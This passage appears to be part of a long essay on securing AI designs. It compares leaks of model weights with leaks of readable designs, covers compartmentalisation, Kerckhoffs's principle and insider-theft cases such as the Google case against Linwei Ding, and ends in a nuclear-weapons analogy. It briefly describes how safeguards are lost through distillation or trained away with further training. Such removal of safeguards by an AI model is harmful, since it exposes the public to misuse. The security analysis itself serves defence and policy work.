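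A distilled copy can still be more dangerous than the original in one respect. Anthropic warns that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that if the copy's developer releases its weights, anyone can use it without those safeguards.

Hiding how a model works does little to prevent this kind of copying, because the copier needs only the model's answers. If customers could question a legible AI, a rival could train an ordinary neural network on its answers too. The copy would have some of the original's abilities but would not be legible.

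## The case that legibility helps the defender

On this view, legibility limits the damage from a leak. A company can split a readable program into parts and give each part to different people, so an insider can leak only the part they hold. The company can't divide a trained network this way, because a single skill usually draws on weights throughout the file. Developers can also remove dangerous functions from a legible system before releasing it, and reviewers can check whether someone has tampered with it.

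### Dividing a design between people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle of their scheme for protecting algorithmic insights, and the experts they consulted strongly agreed that it was essential. Compartmentalisation limits what they call the "blast radius" of a theft. Their scheme has five levels, based on the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights.

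An invented company illustrates the levels. One team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on another team, has to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an intruder in her account or her team's systems gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read | The recipe |
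| 1 | She opens the other team's files on a secure, logged system | The recipe and every other team's files |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's work and the summary |
| 3 | An authorised researcher writes a summary that omits the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, with a greater risk of setting off an alarm |
| 4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a mark that identifies her | The same, even with full control of her team's servers, because each compartment has its own encryption keys |
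| 5 | Administrators who can't see the technical content pass on her request, and the summary arrives on a storage device under guard | The same, with no network connection to the other team |

The biggest improvement comes at level 2, where the intruder no longer gets the recipe. This requires little more than some discipline from managers. The higher levels mainly stop stronger attackers from crossing the same boundary. At level 5, a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit someone in each compartment separately. These are the researchers' own scenarios, not tests of real companies.

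A legible design should be easy to compartmentalise. Programmers already divide large programs into modules, and someone working on one module usually needs to know only what the others accept and return. But nobody can usefully divide an idea that fits on a page. Compartmentalisation therefore works best on a long program made of many separate parts. No employee could memorise such a program, so the remaining danger is that one person with broad access copies all the files, which compartmentalisation addresses.

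AI tools can undo the division. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might reveal one team's secrets to another. This would be a particular problem for the French proposal to build AI through code review, because the language model that writes the changes would need access to much of the program.

### What the division costs

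Level 3 is noticeably inconvenient, and level 4 affects employees' private lives. They need approval for foreign travel and must report relationships that might expose them to pressure. They can work remotely only from a few approved offices, and guards may search them when they leave a secure area. They must also take holidays, so that whoever covers for them can notice any misuse.

At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and moving between them may require a cooling-off period. The company bans remote work on protected insights, restricts travel further and may require employees to live on site. Only people cleared by a single government get access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the rule against working across compartments especially difficult for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts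 largely agreed that strong measures were very expensive but necessary against the most capable attackers. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth it for a particular company.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that some extreme security measures could destroy the advantage they were meant to protect. Compartmentalisation puts fewer people on each research problem, and requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers AI companies depend on. No leading company was then more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a company could not accept measures that halved its pace or annoyed its researchers so much that they joined a rival.

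Brundage still believes that companies can defend some things against the most capable states. He recommends concentrating on weights, which are huge and which almost nobody needs to handle directly. He also wants governments to fund some of the security research, so that each company doesn't bear the full cost. But he suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because people can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two.

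Brundage's advice fits legible AI poorly. He reasons that algorithmic secrets matter only because they help companies produce better weights or use them more effectively, on hardware that governments can control. If a readable program did the work itself, there might be no weights to guard, and the company would have to protect the kind of secret he considers too expensive to protect.

### Reviewing a design that nobody sees whole

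Compartmentalisation also conflicts with the main reason for building a legible system, which is to let people check it. Two modules that each look harmless can do something dangerous together. In the daisy recogniser, a later network could adapt to an earlier one that had learned the wrong task, and a reviewer who saw only one of the two might have missed this.

In the earlier example of 100 reviewers, each 99 percent likely to keep a secret, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one leaks the whole design if all of them see it. If the company instead divides the design into ten parts and shows each part to ten reviewers, the chance of some leak is still 63 percent, but the chance that all ten parts leak is less than one in ten billion. The trade-off is that no reviewer has seen more than one part, so nobody has reviewed any of the 45 pairs of parts together.

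Adding one equally reliable reviewer who sees everything raises the chance of a complete leak to 1 percent, and adding five raises it to about 5 percent. The calculation assumes leaks are independent, and an intelligence service that tried to recruit someone in every compartment would have a better chance of getting the whole design. Even so, most of the remaining risk comes from the few people who can see the whole design, who are also the only ones who can check how the parts work together.

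### Removing functions and detecting tampering

Under the French proposal, reviewers would delete dangerous functions from a program, and a thief would have to write them again. Training a neural network to refuse harmful requests gives less protection, because a thief can undo the refusals with more training.

How much protection this gives depends on how hard the missing function is to write. Deleting it would help if it contained years of specialised work, but much less if the rest of the system could work out the same thing or a good coding model could replace it. Software companies also normally keep earlier versions of their code, so an insider might be able to take the program as it was before the deletion. Trimming therefore protects mainly against misuse of the released copy.

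Legibility offers a clearer advantage against tampering. Anyone can compare a weights file's digital fingerprint with the original's to confirm that the file hasn't changed. But that comparison doesn't reveal whether someone corrupted the training data before the file existed. With source code, reviewers can read each change and see who made it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend, from level 4, that independent parties be able to rebuild critical software from its source and get an identical copy. A mismatch would expose anything added after the review. Users could run the same check on a copy from elsewhere, such as an altered version of leaked code.

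Reviewers can still miss malicious code they have read. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write clear, innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehaved. The best entries looked like honest mistakes even after someone found the fault, so reviewers who want to catch all sabotage may have to catch almost every bug. Strict coding rules make bugs easier to catch. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, requires almost every loop to have a limit on its repetitions that an automatic checker can confirm.

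Marking copies to identify a leaker works less well on readable material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest giving different groups slightly different versions of a secret, so that a leaked version identifies the group it came from. But someone who understands a design can remove the marks by rewriting it in their own way.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Many security specialists distrust any system that is safe only while nobody understands it. The classic statement of this view comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. According to *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), one rule was that the enemy should be able to steal the system "without causing trouble", and another was that users should be able to remember and change the keys easily. The modern version is that a cipher's security should depend only on its key, and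 that its designers should assume everything else is public.

A modern cipher might use a key of 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 different keys. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all, even if its owner knew exactly how the cipher worked. If a key leaks, the users choose another one and keep the same cipher.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* extended the idea to computer security under the name "open design". If protection depends on keys or passwords, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it. By the same reasoning, showing a legible design to auditors would not weaken its protection, provided the design itself did not need to stay secret.

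Keeping a flaw secret can leave users exposed to criminals who already know about it. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, describes in *Internet Shield* (2003) how locksmiths had known for more than a century that someone with one office key could make a master key for the whole building. They didn't tell their customers, who kept buying the flawed locks although safer designs existed. Criminals knew too, and in 1994 a thief made a master key to a set of hotel safe-deposit boxes and stole $1.5 million in jewels. Schneier argues that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security.

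Schneier's other example is less favourable to openness. In early 2003, a self-copying program called SQL Slammer disrupted Seattle's emergency telephone service and many of Bank of America's cash machines. It exploited a flaw that a researcher had made public six months earlier. Microsoft had released a fix at the same time, but many users evidently had not installed it. The disclosure led to the fix but may also have helped the attacker.

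Kerckhoffs's principle applies to the locks, passwords and monitoring that protect an AI design, so a company should assume that an insider knows how all of them work. It also should not rely on its weights being hard to understand.

The principle does not apply to the design itself. A cipher is only a tool for protecting messages, but the owner of a powerful legible AI may be protecting the program itself, which would work just as well for a thief. Petitcolas concludes more generally that secrets should be few and easy to replace, and an AI design is very hard to replace. Even if the company wrote a new one, the thief could still use the old one. A separate store of learned information could serve partly as a key if the program were useless without it, but it would be slow and expensive to replace, and a copy of the old one would still work. Petitcolas also notes elsewhere that the principle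 only requires designers to treat the method as public while they are creating it, not to publish it.

The legal scholar Peter Swire examined where else the principle might fail in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He started with two slogans that can't both be right everywhere, "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". According to a summary on Princeton's CITP blog, *Security by Obscurity*, he argued that secrecy helps little when attackers can easily learn how a system works by testing it, and more when testing is impossible or difficult. Anyone can buy a lock and take it apart, but a customer who can only question an AI learns much less about its code, so by Swire's test it makes more sense to keep an AI design secret than a lock design.

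A system that relies mainly on obscurity becomes more vulnerable as soon as the secret is out. Purdue University's security centre, CERIAS, accepts that obscurity still provides some protection because it makes an attacker work harder.

### A proposal to leave no complete copy

In June 2026, Goertzel proposed a way to publish most of a design while making its most capable part hard to steal. In Hyperon, that part is the learned know-how for choosing the next reasoning step. He would split it into encrypted pieces held on many machines. The machines would work out each step together, using a cryptographic method that reveals the result but not the pieces. No machine would ever hold all the know-how, so an insider would have no complete file to copy. Because the method takes a lot of computation, the system would do most of its reasoning without it.

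Goertzel says a patient outsider could still imitate the system through distillation, which he calls "the real remaining attack", and authorised users could still misuse it. He adds that protection would be weak early on, before the network had learned much from experience. He says he has only just started on the mathematics, and he reports no test of the method.

### Whether wide spread is safer than concentration

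The arguments so far assume that the spread of a powerful design would be bad. Some people think it would be more dangerous for one company or government to keep the design to itself. Better security doesn't address their concern, because it helps the owner keep control.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel argues that other developers will match any new capability within months, whoever leads. He therefore prefers a network that many people can inspect and govern to a closed laboratory whose owner answers to shareholders or a state. Thousands of independent observers could look for faults in the network and repair them together. He thinks ordinary open-weight models are dangerous, though, because anyone can download one and train away its safeguards. The network he recommends is his own project, so he has an interest in the outcome.

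Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), written in a personal capacity by someone who works on AI safety, makes a political case for spreading AI. It argues that the most capable systems need ever more data, chips and electricity, so power may end up with a few organisations, or with the AI itself, unless people choose otherwise. It accepts that the risks are real but points out that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms, as the United States did when it hunted for Soviet spies in the 1950s. It concludes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", however good its intentions.

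The main reply is that defenders may not have time to respond. An attacker needs only a brief advantage in one field, so defenders have to be ready in all of them. Software companies can repair a flaw after an attack, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading. Goertzel raises this objection himself, conceding that a copy with a tenth of the network's general ability might let a small group cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon. He also admits that a state might rebuild much of the network and that wealthy participants might capture its governance. He answers that secrecy doesn't offer reliable protection either, because spies and rival engineers would eventually obtain the same ability.

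That answer is weaker for biology than for most fields. If secrecy delayed the spread of a dangerous ability by even a year or two, governments could use the time to prepare vaccines and better detection. The case for wide access is much stronger for abilities where people can detect misuse and repair the damage.

In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio recommends several non-profit laboratories under democratic and international control, so that no single failure or owner could decide the outcome. If these laboratories shared a powerful legible design, each would add reviewers who could find faults in the design, but also more insiders able to steal it.

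## What insiders have taken from AI companies

In most of the publicly known cases, insiders took material that a person could read. The best documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that connect thousands of chips to train one large AI model. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, he took 1,255 internal documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said that 105 of them, or a little over 2,400 pages, contained trade secrets.

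### What the Google documents contained

All the secrets concerned the hardware and software for training and running AI, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Some described Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and its systems built from graphics processors, the more common AI chip. Others covered a custom network card and the software that lets the chips communicate and makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. The department does not list any model weights.

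The documents were readable and compact, but far from complete. At 3,000 characters a page, the 2,400 pages of trade-secret documents would contain about 7 MB of text, less than a hundred-thousandth of the space required to store a trillion weights. The files were larger because Ding's collection included thousands of screenshots. He could not have memorized the text, which would take about six days to read aloud without a break.

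Prosecutors and defence lawyers disagreed about what anyone could do with the documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that government experts testified the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years. The defence's expert, Steve Novak, found it "very implausible" that someone could use them to replicate the system or even parts of it, according to The Wire China, a news magazine.

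Ding's lawyers compared the documents to a single piece of a complex puzzle. In their opening statement, they argued that the value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into infrastructure, and that much of the technology was already public in patents (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026).

To convict Ding of theft, the jury had to find that the information was secret, reasonably protected and valuable because it was secret. Documents can meet that test without being enough to build anything, so the jury did not have to decide which expert was right.

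Both experts may also have been partly right, because a good design is worth much more to a builder who already has chips, money and engineers. In early 2023 Ding and a business partner prepared a pitch asking investors for $5 million to $8 million. At about $31,000 per H100 chip, the price in MIRI's treaty proposal, $8 million would buy roughly 250 chips. Ding was soon advertising a platform with tens of thousands of chips, and even 10,000 would cost over $300 million. He may have planned to sell software to customers who had their own chips. He told one backer that a state-owned company in Shanghai would provide computing power and invest 10 million yuan if the backer also took part.

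### Whether anyone built anything

Nobody appears to have built a working system from the documents. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent them to anyone or reopened them after putting them in his personal account. His company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, was a few months old when the FBI searched his home, and he had hired two full-time employees and one part-time employee.

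Ding submitted a product video when he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in start-ups. Prosecutors alleged that it showed him explaining technology Google had built. In November 2023, MiraclePlus agreed to take a 7 percent stake in his company. In his slides at the firm's public event that month, Ding promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and described himself as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build one that large.

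Prosecutors nevertheless linked the documents to the business, telling the jury that Ding copied more of Google's files when potential investors wanted more technical detail. The defence replied that he never used, transferred or tried to sell any of them. Both accounts can be true if he was preparing to use the files later.

Investors also wanted to know whether Ding could make the technology work. One firm that rejected the early 2023 pitch said it left out many technical points and needed to explain the implementation in more depth. A recruiter had already told Ding that another company had doubts about hiring him because Google builds most of its own systems and its engineers may not adapt well elsewhere. Even for someone who had worked on the system, tacit knowledge was tied to Google's own equipment and tools.

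The absence of a working copy is weak evidence that such documents are harmless. Ding had little time to build anything, because the FBI searched his home in January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. An established chip company or cloud provider would have been a much better test of whether the files are harmful, but none is known to have received them.

### How the case ended

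In January 2026 the jury deliberated for about three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria was doubtful about those counts from the start of the hearings that followed. Ding had put the documents in his personal account by April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 or later.

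In June, Chhabria let the trade-secret convictions stand, writing that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). But on 20 August he threw out the seven espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He saw no indication that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, only that Ding later hoped to make money from it. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

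On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction.

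In October the US government sanctioned Ding's company, as well as MiraclePlus and three investment partnerships linked to it. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. It could cover an investor in Ding's company even if the company never built anything, so the sanctions are not evidence that anyone used the documents.

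### Files and source code in other cases

In an older case, the recipient was better equipped. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, took thousands of files shortly before he left in 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. The project had become a separate company, Waymo, which sued Uber in 2017 and settled a year later for Uber shares worth about $245 million.

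In 2020 Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one document, an internal report on the project's progress. A judge sentenced him to 18 months, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he went to prison. Uber denied that Waymo's secrets had reached its technology. But in November 2019 it told shareholders that an independent expert, appointed under the settlement, had objected to certain functions in its self-driving software, and that it might have to redesign them or buy a licence. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing that a competitor benefited. Unlike Ding, Uber already had cars, money and a large engineering team.

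Engineers can read source code and, with the right equipment, run it. Guangzhi Cao, who worked on Tesla's driver-assistance system Autopilot, admitted copying its source code to a personal account before he joined the Chinese carmaker Xpeng in 2019. He denied passing it on, and Tesla settled its lawsuit against him in 2021. The code alone would not have given Xpeng a working Autopilot, which also depends on trained neural networks and Tesla's cameras and computers.

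In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI, and that the files could save a competitor years of work. A federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

In September xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. It alleged that another engineer had taken source code, and that a former finance executive had brought OpenAI knowledge of how xAI builds data centres so quickly. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it, finding that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal or that the new employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI. The ruling did not decide xAI's separate claims against Li.

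### A recorder in a conference room

In the most recent case, on 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. He is accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI dismissed him the day he was arrested.

OpenAI staff found the recorder about two days after it was installed, according to the criminal complaint summarised in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). Executives regularly used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings there. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and nobody has said publicly what it captured or whether anyone received a recording.

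Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or with espionage. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reported that they allege he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and preparing to leave the country. His lawyer has called the allegations "wholly out of character". He remained in custody after his plea, with another hearing due on 17 November.

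TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone accessed its model weights. If the arrested engineer did hide a recorder in the meeting room, the engineer was after the kind of material that companies find hardest to protect. It might pick up a compact idea or the reasons for a decision, but not a long program.

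### The cases by form of material

The only clear case of an insider leaking a leading AI company's weights is the Mistral leak, in which the insider worked for one of Mistral's customers.

| Form of material | Case | What the taker could do with it | How the case stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and diagrams | Google, 2022–23 (Ding) | Shorten the design of a similar system, given chips, money and engineers | Seven trade-secret convictions, under appeal |
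| Design files and a progress report | Google's self-driving project, 2015–16 (Levandowski) | Help a well-equipped competitor with its own design | Guilty plea to one count in 2020; pardoned in 2021 |
| Source code | Tesla, 2018–19 (Cao) | Study it or reuse parts; Cao denied sharing it | Settled in 2021 |
| Confidential files (alleged) | xAI, 2025 (Li) | Save a competitor years of work, according to xAI | Civil claims against Li; related suit against OpenAI dismissed in February 2026, with leave to amend |
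| Speech (alleged) | OpenAI, 2026 (Alfozan) | Learn about research and plans, if the recorder captured any | Pleaded not guilty in November 2026 |
| Weights | Mistral, 2024 (a customer's employee) | Run the model straight away | Mistral confirmed the leak |

In five of the six cases, the material was readable, or allegedly so. Only the leaked weights were a complete system that the taker could run without further work. The cases are consistent both with the view that insiders mostly take what people can read and with the view that losing weights does more immediate damage.

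These cases are a poor guide to what would happen if someone stole a powerful legible AI. Ding's documents described machinery that would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to reproduce. A thief could use a legible AI without that expense if it was complete and ran on ordinary computers.

### More people can reach documents than weights

Differences in access could produce this pattern even if insiders had no preference for readable material. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he took, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted to limit read access to a company's weights to a few dozen people at most.

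Suppose 160,000 people can open a company's documents, 50 can copy its weights, and each of them has a one in 100,000 chance per year of stealing whatever they can reach. The company should expect 1.6 document thefts a year and one theft of weights every 2,000 years. The rate is invented, but any rate shared by both groups would give 3,200 document thefts for every theft of weights. A long run of document thefts is therefore very weak evidence of what thieves would choose if they could reach both.

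A better test would divide the number of thefts of each kind by the number of people who had the opportunity to commit them, but no AI company publishes those figures. Insiders also tend to take material they encounter in their own work. Ding, for example, worked on computing infrastructure and took documents about it.

If a company gave thousands of engineers and reviewers access to a legible design, the design would be as exposed as Google's documents were. Keeping the complete program on guarded servers and letting only a few dozen people copy it would make its exposure much closer to that of weights, however easy the program was to read.

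### Thefts that nobody notices

Google nearly missed Ding's theft. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that he had moved 66 files to a personal account, and an investigator questioned him by video. Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator did not know about the rest of the 14,000 pages and closed the case.

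About three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google about Ding's presentation in Beijing, and Google suspended his access within about an hour. Its monitoring software was recording some six million uploads and downloads a day, but it was the tip that exposed him. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who follows Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding had been unusually blatant because he advertised the technology he was accused of stealing.

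A more careful thief would have been harder for Google to detect, so the public record probably overrepresents people who copied files clumsily or boasted about the results, compared with those who worked quietly for an intelligence service. RAND's experts ranked human sources as the top threat, and these cases neither confirm nor refute that ranking.

Some kinds of theft may also be easier to detect than others. Copying a terabyte of weights from a guarded server should set off more alarms than copying a few megabytes of text, and taking away an idea in memory sets off none. If so, the public record misses more thefts of readable material than of weights, and the gap between the two is even wider than the record shows. But a state able to copy weights might also be able to hide the transfer.

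### Knowledge that changes jobs legally

Most of the know-how that leaves AI companies probably leaves lawfully, with employees who change jobs. In 2022 the chairman of a Beijing company that had hired Ding asked him to tell its software team about Google's internal library, and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but not knowledge, once someone had left the job.

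He was only partly right. American law can protect a trade secret that a former employee has memorised, as well as one on a hard drive. But former employees may use their general skill and experience, and the boundary between that and a trade secret is often unclear. Someone who has learned that a certain approach fails can avoid it at the next company without disclosing anything. California, where Google and OpenAI are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

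Almost none of this movement of employees appears in court records, yet a competitor that hires several people from the same team may learn more than it could have from Ding's documents. The dismissal of xAI's complaint against OpenAI illustrates how hard such hiring is to challenge in court. A company has to show more than that its former employees work for a competitor and know valuable things.

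A legible design could make these moves matter more, because a departing engineer could also explain parts of the finished system. Compartmentalisation would limit how many parts each person knew, but a competitor could learn about more of them by hiring people from several teams.

Memory would also limit what an insider could take. Ding's lawyers described the files as personal notes to help him retain knowledge of his work at Google. Even by that account, an engineer with four years' experience of the system did not rely on his memory for the details.

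## What written designs did for the spread of nuclear weapons

Linwei Ding had neither the chips nor the engineers to use Google's documents, so his case can't show what a well-equipped recipient would do with a stolen design. The Soviet Union was such a recipient. In June 1945, weeks before the first American atomic test, a spy gave it a detailed description of the bomb, and in August 1949 it exploded a close copy. Scientists and historians still disagree about how much the description helped.

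Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, made the best-known argument that a written design is worth less than it seems. In a 1995 study, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, they argued that making a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, or unwritten skill. Anyone can copy a document, but someone who lacks a skill and has no teacher must develop it from scratch, and they saw no reason in principle why that should be easier than it was for the first people who did it.

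MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that people could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they explained that if the present designers died without training successors, their skills would be lost. Textbook physics would survive, but a government that wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original effort. Ritchie (2023) uses the same idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, which lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

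If nuclear weapons are a good guide to AI, someone who stole a perfectly clear design would still have most of the work left to do.

### The people Los Alamos turned out to need

The founders of the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, greatly underestimated their task. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that three experienced physicists and about three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicist Eugene Wigner had warned a friend not to join, because he thought that assembling a bomb would be easy once the material was available.

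Most of the unexpected work was practical engineering, but some of the growth had other causes, such as a decision to purify plutonium on the site. One of the worst setbacks came from a missing fact. In 1944 the physicists found that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from their earlier samples, and they had to abandon one of their designs. Once someone has discovered such a fact, a spy can pass it on in a sentence. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that other missing knowledge might also have been possible to write down, although they think the historical record suggests otherwise.

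Their second kind of evidence comes from interviews with weapons designers at Los Alamos and its sister laboratory, Livermore. By the late 1980s the designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but they still did not trust the programs without experienced judgement. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured strength of an explosion came within 25 percent of it. A new designer with a suitable physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee had tried to put all this knowledge into a secret textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

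These designers had a reason to stress their own judgement, because their laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that designers who supported a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the laboratories' computer specialists did not claim that the programs were enough. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons that leave little room for error. Simpler weapons tolerate more error, so their makers may need less judgement.

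Livermore's own early history is a better test case because, when the laboratory opened in September 1952, staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written down and draw on the national stock of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Only a few of them had designed a weapon before. Their first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed badly, and the first left its tower standing. Their first successful test was in March 1955.

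But Livermore's designers had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Their failures show that access to an existing design does not make people good at inventing a different one, not that these designers would have failed to make a copy.

### The Soviet copy

Klaus Fuchs, who gave the description to the Soviet Union, was an insider closely involved with central parts of the bomb he described. He was a German physicist who had fled to Britain in 1933, and he worked on the British atomic project from 1941 and on the American one from 1943, according to the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2020). In March 1950 a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

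His papers reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team. Khariton's group was already working on its own bomb but switched to the American design because it had been shown to work. In an interview with Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Khariton said the sketches came without all the calculations. "We had to repeat all the work done by the Americans," he said, partly to make sure the papers were not a trick.

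The copying took far more people than Khariton had expected. He first asked for 70 for the new design laboratory, and officials wondered why he wanted so many, but he needed many times that number. The physicists had the most trouble with mass production, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy to run it.

Estimates of the time Fuchs saved the Soviets range from six months to three years. Khariton gave the highest, two or three years. Georgy Flerov, the physicist who had urged Stalin to start nuclear research, put it at one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that it was between one and two years, according to the newspaper article *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a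 more recent estimate of six months to two years.

Soviet scientists had a motive to give low estimates of how much espionage had helped. Some former intelligence officers were claiming the credit for the bomb, and Khariton and Smirnov (1993) wrote *The Khariton version* to refute them. That motive makes Khariton's own high estimate more believable. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the project, also wrote at the time that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research", according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) account of the historian David Holloway's work.

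The first Soviet test came four years and two months after the description arrived. If the test would otherwise have come one or two years later, the description shortened the project by a fifth to a third. That is a large gain from a single spy's papers, but the Soviets still had to do most of the work.

Much of that work had nothing to do with bomb design. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway cites official figures showing that more than 600,000 people were involved by 1951. About half were looking for uranium or mining it, and over 200,000 more were in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, the plutonium centre and similar places. In 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough uranium. That year Khariton helped to find 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden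 in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By these estimates, the find saved about as much time as the low end of what Flerov and Dean credited to Fuchs.

The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had worked at Los Alamos, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that the reactor that made plutonium for the Soviet bomb did not start until June 1948, 14 months before the test. Khariton had moved to the new design laboratory in April 1946, so his team had more than two years to learn the work before that reactor produced any plutonium. With plutonium available from the beginning, the team might have finished much sooner, or its inexperience might have proved the real obstacle. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that they can't tell from the record which would have happened. Apart from Livermore, every programme they studied had to produce its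 own material while it was designing a weapon.

Fuchs's papers also contained the errors of the project he took them from. The early American ideas he passed on for the much more powerful hydrogen bomb turned out to be wrong, so the Soviet physicists had to work out their own design. In 1953 they tested a weapon that worked on a different principle from the American one. With the atomic bomb, they learned enough from making a copy of the American design to improve on it. In 1951 they tested their own design, which according to Khariton was much smaller than the American bomb and twice as powerful.

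### Britain had the people as well

If personal experience was the main thing the Soviet team lacked, Britain should have found it easier to copy the American bomb. More than 20 scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, some of them in central roles. An American law of 1946 ended the collaboration, and the British had to leave their written records behind. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to reproduce the bomb without repeating all the work. Fuchs was especially helpful, because his spying had given him an excellent memory of what the laboratory had done.

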